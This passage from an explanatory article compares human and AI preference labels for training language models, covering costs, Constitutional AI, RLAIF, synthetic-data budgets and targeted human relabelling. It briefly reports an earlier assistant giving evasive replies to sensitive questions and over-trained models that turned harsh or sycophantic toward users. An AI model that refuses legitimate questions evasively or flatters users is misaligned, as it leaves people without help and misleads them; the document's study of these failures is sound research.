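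Kim and colleagues propose another shortcut, which limits training to two rounds. Half the answers in each round come from the current policy, and the other half from a set the developer chooses in advance to be as informative as possible. They prove that this removes the dependence on the starting model's coverage. But choosing the set requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and they did not test this method in their experiments.

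### Who labels the fresh samples

Tang's, Kim's and Zhang's teams used models to label all the fresh pairs in their experiments. Tang's team used a preference model trained on the original data, Kim's used existing reward models, and Zhang's trained its own. These methods reduce the need for human labels in the same way that PPO does.

Using people instead would be expensive. A standard run in Tang and colleagues' study had 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each, which would require 128,000 human judgments. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgment, these would cost at least \$128,000, and training would have to pause after every step while raters worked. Collecting the judgments in a few large batches would reduce the delay but not the cost.

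Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, tried to reduce the number of newly judged pairs of answers that training needs. Their method adds one new pair at each step and trains on it together with pairs from an existing dataset. An extra term in the loss encourages the policy to try answers unlike those it has already seen. They prove that, in a simplified setting, combining the two sources can require fewer samples than using either alone, even if the existing data by itself would produce a poor policy.

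A learned judge costs little to run, but its preferences limit what the policy can learn. Kim and colleagues note that training in rounds makes the policy converge on the preferences of whoever does the labelling. If the judge rates long answers higher than people do, better coverage will only lead the policy to longer answers sooner. The clearest evidence that fresh human labels are worth having is still OpenAI's 2019 experiment with summaries.

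## Human and AI labels on the same budget

A language model can also make the original judgments, so that nobody has to read the pairs. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in 2022, and a team at Google compared AI labels with human ones in 2023. Both projects measured what a given number of labels achieved, but a developer with a budget also needs to know how far the money goes, because one human label can cost as much as a hundred AI labels.

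### Principles in place of harmlessness labels

Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion as harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would decline harmful requests but explain why, and they wanted to train it without any human labels for harm. Instead, people would write a short list of principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

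The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which answers 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and another language model wrote the rest. The helpful model then criticizes its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, rewrites the answer, and repeats the process until it has four revisions. Training on these revisions produces the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

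That policy then writes two answers to each prompt. A second language model, the feedback model, reads both along with one randomly chosen principle and picks the better answer. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for the two options become the label. Bai and colleagues mixed these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both, so people still supplied 43% of the judgments.

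When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% for nearly every choice, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model has to score the two answers 4.6 apart to match a target of 99%, but only 0.41 apart to match a target of 60%.

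Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models less harmful than Anthropic's human-feedback models at the same level of helpfulness. But the crowdworkers' instructions favored the new method. Anthropic told them to prefer a reply that explained its objection to an evasive one, while the people whose harmlessness labels trained the human-feedback models had received no such instruction. Too much training on AI labels also made some models harsh with users, or led them to tell users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any provocative prompt.

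### The same pairs with both kinds of label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) isolated the effect of the labels by keeping the answers fixed in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of dialogues, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large choose between the same answers that people had compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2.

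The order of the two summaries sometimes decided the label. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest version did so in 56%. The researchers therefore presented every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table gives the share of comparisons in which human raters preferred the trained policy to the model before reinforcement learning. For harmless dialogue, it gives the share of replies they considered harmless, which was 64% before reinforcement learning.

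| Labels | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The differences on summarization and helpful dialogue were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The AI-label policy's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant.

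PaLM 2 may still have judged answers differently from people. The reward model trained on its labels predicted new human choices for helpfulness 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. PaLM 2 itself matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, and Lee and colleagues compared this with an agreement rate of 73% to 77% for people. But they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which are presumably easier.

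Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. When both setups used a labeler of the same size, raters preferred the summaries from this version 60% of the time. However, this version increases the number of answers a language model has to process, because it must score every new sample.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that a label costs 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person. The model figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labeling. It covers reading a prompt of about 830 tokens twice and writing a short explanation each time, but not setting up the model. The human figure uses Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words and leaves out training the raters.

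### What \$1,000 buys

Lee and colleagues used about as many AI labels as human ones, so their comparison leaves out most of the advantage of cheaper labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, gave each kind of data the same budget instead. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), first to imitate the winning answers and then on the pairs with DPO.

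The human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, Anthropic's dialogues, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose preferences are inferred from Reddit users' votes on comments. The human data for summarization came from OpenAI's Reddit comparisons.

Two other open models produced the synthetic data. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B from the Tülu 3 project took on randomly chosen personas, wrote conversations or Reddit posts, and gave two answers or summaries for each. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B then compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided the winner.

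Nearly all the money went on judging. Writing some 214,000 helpfulness conversations cost \$15.56, while judging the 105,882 that survived filtering cost \$1,052.67. That comes to about 1 cent per pair, or 0.03 cents per vote. Summaries cost about 2 cents per pair. For human data, Banerjee and colleagues assumed a price of \$1.30 per example, which gives these quantities:

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
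|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| \$400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| \$1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| \$13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

At these prices, one human example costs as much as 127 synthetic helpfulness pairs or 67 synthetic summary pairs. Labeling a pair with Lee and colleagues' two-reading procedure would cost about 0.06 cents with Qwen-3-32B at the July 2026 rates that Banerjee and colleagues used, roughly a hundredth of the 2023 estimate.

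### Early gains and a late recovery

Each trained model answered 2,048 test prompts, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, compared the answers with the preferred ones in the original human datasets. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the helpfulness win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen, and Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at \$1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that, with one small generator and one judge, pairs beyond the first several thousand added little new information.

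Alongside the decline, the share of Olmo's answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Developers can measure this without paying for any judgments, but the researchers recommend using it only as a reason to run a full evaluation.

By contrast, models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level on budgets up to \$1,000. With 10,000 examples, at an estimated cost of \$13,000, Llama and Qwen passed their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarization, none of the three models did as well with human data as with synthetic data. Qwen started at a 41% win rate, dropped to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and reached 52% with 10,000. Spending another \$2,600 raised it by only one point.

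Results depended heavily on the source of the human data. Models trained on SHP ended up worse than the untrained ones, even after the researchers restricted the topics and removed close votes. Reddit users reward jokes and early comments as well as useful ones, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Lee and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement from training on SHP with either human or AI labels once they corrected for length. Anthropic's data fell between SHP and HelpSteer3, according to the main text of *Human or Synthetic?*, but the paper's appendix lists Anthropic's data as used only for evaluation and as a template.

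Mixing the two kinds of data didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a \$13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. At 99%, the budget buys 9,900 human examples plus either 12,700 synthetic helpfulness pairs or 6,700 synthetic summary pairs. For summarization with Llama, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Losing 1% to 5% of the human examples can't account for the drop from 59%, so the two kinds of data probably taught the model conflicting preferences. Lee and colleagues had also seen no benefit from mixing. Their policy trained with both kinds of label beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone.

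### Whether the comparison is fair

The price of \$1.30 comes from another Anthropic project, whose data the experiment didn't use. In that project, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, at a cost of at least \$60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves with prices from \$1.00 to \$1.60 and reached the same conclusions, but the real range is wider. HelpSteer3 used three to five raters for each pair, so 10,000 pairs would cost at least \$30,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgment. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents each, 10,000 comparisons of summaries would cost \$6,700.

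Even the lower estimate wouldn't change which source is better on a small budget. The price of human examples would have to fall to 10 cents each for 10,000 of them to cost no more than the largest synthetic dataset in the experiment. But a developer who wants a generally helpful chatbot doesn't have to pay for human examples, since all the human datasets in the study are free to download. The price matters most to a developer who needs judgments that nobody has collected yet, a case the study didn't test.

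The small human datasets also gave the models very little training. Every model made two passes through its data in batches of 16, so 76 human examples amounted to about ten updates in each of the two stages, compared with more than 1,200 for the synthetic helpfulness data that cost the same \$100. Ten updates are unlikely to teach a model with no chat training to stop at the end of an answer, whoever chose the examples. More passes through the human data might have narrowed the early gap or led to overfitting. The experiment can't separate the effect of having few human examples from the effect of training too little.

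The comparison also changes the answers along with the labels. The human-labeled summaries came largely from models that OpenAI trained in 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a much newer one. Imitating better summaries would help a model even if the labels were no better. Lee and colleagues' older experiment is more informative on this point because its two sets of labels covered the same answers.

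A language model judged which outputs were better, and there is little evidence that people would agree with it. Two of the researchers each judged 50 comparisons per task. For helpfulness, they agreed with each other on 80% and with the AI judge on 72% and 76%. For summaries, they agreed with each other on only 60%. With 50 comparisons, the 95% margin on that figure is about plus or minus 14 points, so it is compatible with random guessing. The judge's instructions for summaries also ranked length and format above accuracy and coverage. This penalizes models that haven't learned when to stop writing, and would have hurt those trained on a few hundred human examples most.

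The price of synthetic data leaves out the human work it depends on. Both the generator and the labeler had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The generator also saw a human example from the original datasets each time it wrote a conversation or post, and the researchers filtered its output to match the human data in length. The 1-cent price is right for a developer who can use these models as they are, but the judgments would not cost the same without earlier human feedback.

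The tests covered helpfulness in ordinary conversations and summary quality, where a reader can often see which answer is better. None of them measured whether a model's values had changed.

Lambert writes that leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones for supervised fine-tuning. It is not publicly known how much human and how much AI preference data goes into the latest models.

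### Moral and safety questions

AI labels aren't always worse than human labels for sensitive material. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared TikTok hate speech classifiers trained on human or AI labels. Three of the four classifiers scored 0.024 to 0.057 higher with AI labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the fourth scored 0.014 lower. The AI labels cost less than \$100 and the human labels between \$100 and \$400. However, the scoring gave more weight to posts the human annotators agreed on, so the results are least informative about contested posts.

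Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, looked for the cases where human judgment adds most. They collected human and AI labels for 10,000 pairs, then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would do with any combination of the two. A reward model trained on the combination chosen this way scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than one trained on either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on complex prompts and prompts that raised moderate safety concerns. A plausible reason is that a request for bomb-making instructions is easy for anyone to judge, while a question about medication doses could come from a nurse or from someone in danger.

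Disagreement between a person and a model doesn't show which of them is wrong. PaLM 2 matched human choices on at most 72% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of the pairs they checked, so the human labels are a poor standard for finding the model's errors.

Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. On average, 92% of Qwen-3-32B's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, but the votes all came from one judge, not 32 people. Suppose a user is in mourning and 60 of 100 people prefer a secular reply. A judge with the secular leaning of the 21 models in the five-country survey might prefer that reply in all 32 votes, and the data would then omit the other 40 people's preference. Under Coyne's distinction between roles, such a judge may extend the designers' judgments, but it is weak evidence of a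 community's views and has no authority to represent it.

Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels can pass on a model's biases, which further training can amplify. They recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, so labels in those fields would still cost the hourly rates described earlier.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Random mixing spends most of the human budget on pairs that a model would have labeled correctly anyway. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the pairs that the model would get wrong. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then subtract the reward of the response GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it preferred. A large positive difference means the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices, while a small or negative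 difference suggests a mistake.

Suppose the gaps rise sharply above 2. The method keeps GPT-4o's labels for pairs above 2 and reverses those for pairs below −2 without human review. People label the remaining pairs from −2 upwards until the budget runs out. Their labels count several times in the next round of training, which produces a new reward model and a new set of doubtful pairs. In the main experiments, people labeled only 6% or 7% of the full dataset.

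The researchers then trained policies with DPO on the finished labels. The table gives each policy's win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | Anthropic's dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labeled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with doubtful pairs labeled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
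| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At \$1.30 per human label and 1 cent per AI label, having people label 100,000 pairs would cost \$130,000. Having a model label all of them and people relabel 6,000 would cost about \$8,800. On the dialogues, each human label improved the reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much when people relabeled doubtful pairs as when they relabeled random ones. On the summaries, the improvement was 5.3 times as large. This could explain why Lee's and Banerjee's teams saw no gain from mixing human and AI labels without selecting which pairs people labeled.

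The reported accuracy should be read with caution. After the full dataset was relabeled, the reward model agreed with the human test labels on 91.8% of dialogue pairs, while Lee and colleagues' models reached only 72% to 76% on human labels from the same source. The "human" labels in this test were probably much more consistent than the crowdworkers' original choices, so the method may save less when raters disagree.

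The method also detects only labels that don't fit GPT-4o's usual pattern, so it misses cases in which the pattern itself is wrong. If GPT-4o always preferred the secular reply, the reward model would learn that preference, the gaps would be large and positive, and none of these pairs would be flagged as doubtful and sent to a religious rater. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the confident labels, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A developer concerned about values would do better to check more of these labels and to choose them by subject rather than by the model's confidence.

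Other teams send hard cases to better models. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a reward model that passes uncertain cases to a stronger language model, which generalizes better but costs more to run. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models, researchers gave AI labelers almost the same guidelines as their human annotators, along with up to eight other pairs and notes on what each was meant to test. For difficult tasks, they used models that could search the web. Searching makes factual labels more reliable, but it can't determine which of two values should take priority.

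### Training from written principles

Written principles are cheap to change. If Anthropic had revised its constitution, relabeling the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would have cost about \$1,900 at Banerjee and colleagues' price for synthetic data, or about \$238,000 at their price for human data. Bai and colleagues gave cheaper revision as one reason for their method. Another was transparency, since people can read 16 principles but can't work out what a model learned by reading tens of thousands of labels.

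Bai and colleagues chose the principles informally for research and thought that a larger group of people should develop any future version. Using more principles made the revised answers more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores.

Many organizations have documents that describe their values but aren't written as instructions for a model. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) turned two such documents into training data: IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A program split each document into short passages. For each passage, a larger model wrote questions with answers based on the text. It then wrote more questions, each with one answer faithful to the passage's values and one that contradicted them, so nobody had to judge which answer in the pair was preferred.

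The 78 passages from IBM's guidelines produced 164,000 such pairs, about 2,100 per passage. The researchers trained Mistral-7B first on the ordinary questions and answers, then on the pairs with DPO. For the IBM document, the finished model won 61.5% of its comparisons with other methods on average. A model that was trained on the raw text and could also look up a relevant passage won 52.4%.

Almost all of that gain came from the ordinary questions and answers. Adding the preference pairs raised the win rate from 60.3% to 61.5% for IBM's guidelines and lowered it from 64.9% to 64.0% for the Universal Declaration, both well within the margin of error. An answer written to contradict a rule may be too obviously wrong to teach a model much. The evaluation used an AI judge and questions from the same synthetic process, so it measured how faithfully the model reproduced the document, not whether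 employees or anyone else would approve of its decisions in a real conflict of interest.

OpenAI publishes the principles for its own models in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI says one of its main reasons for having the Model Spec is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

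Broad principles cover more situations than narrow rules, but people apply them less consistently, as DeepMind found with Sparrow. If a user asks for help with a risky diet, for example, respecting the user's choice and protecting their health may call for different replies. The labeler has to choose between them, and a model that does this thousands of times, at a cent per label, will apply its own interpretation of the principles every time.
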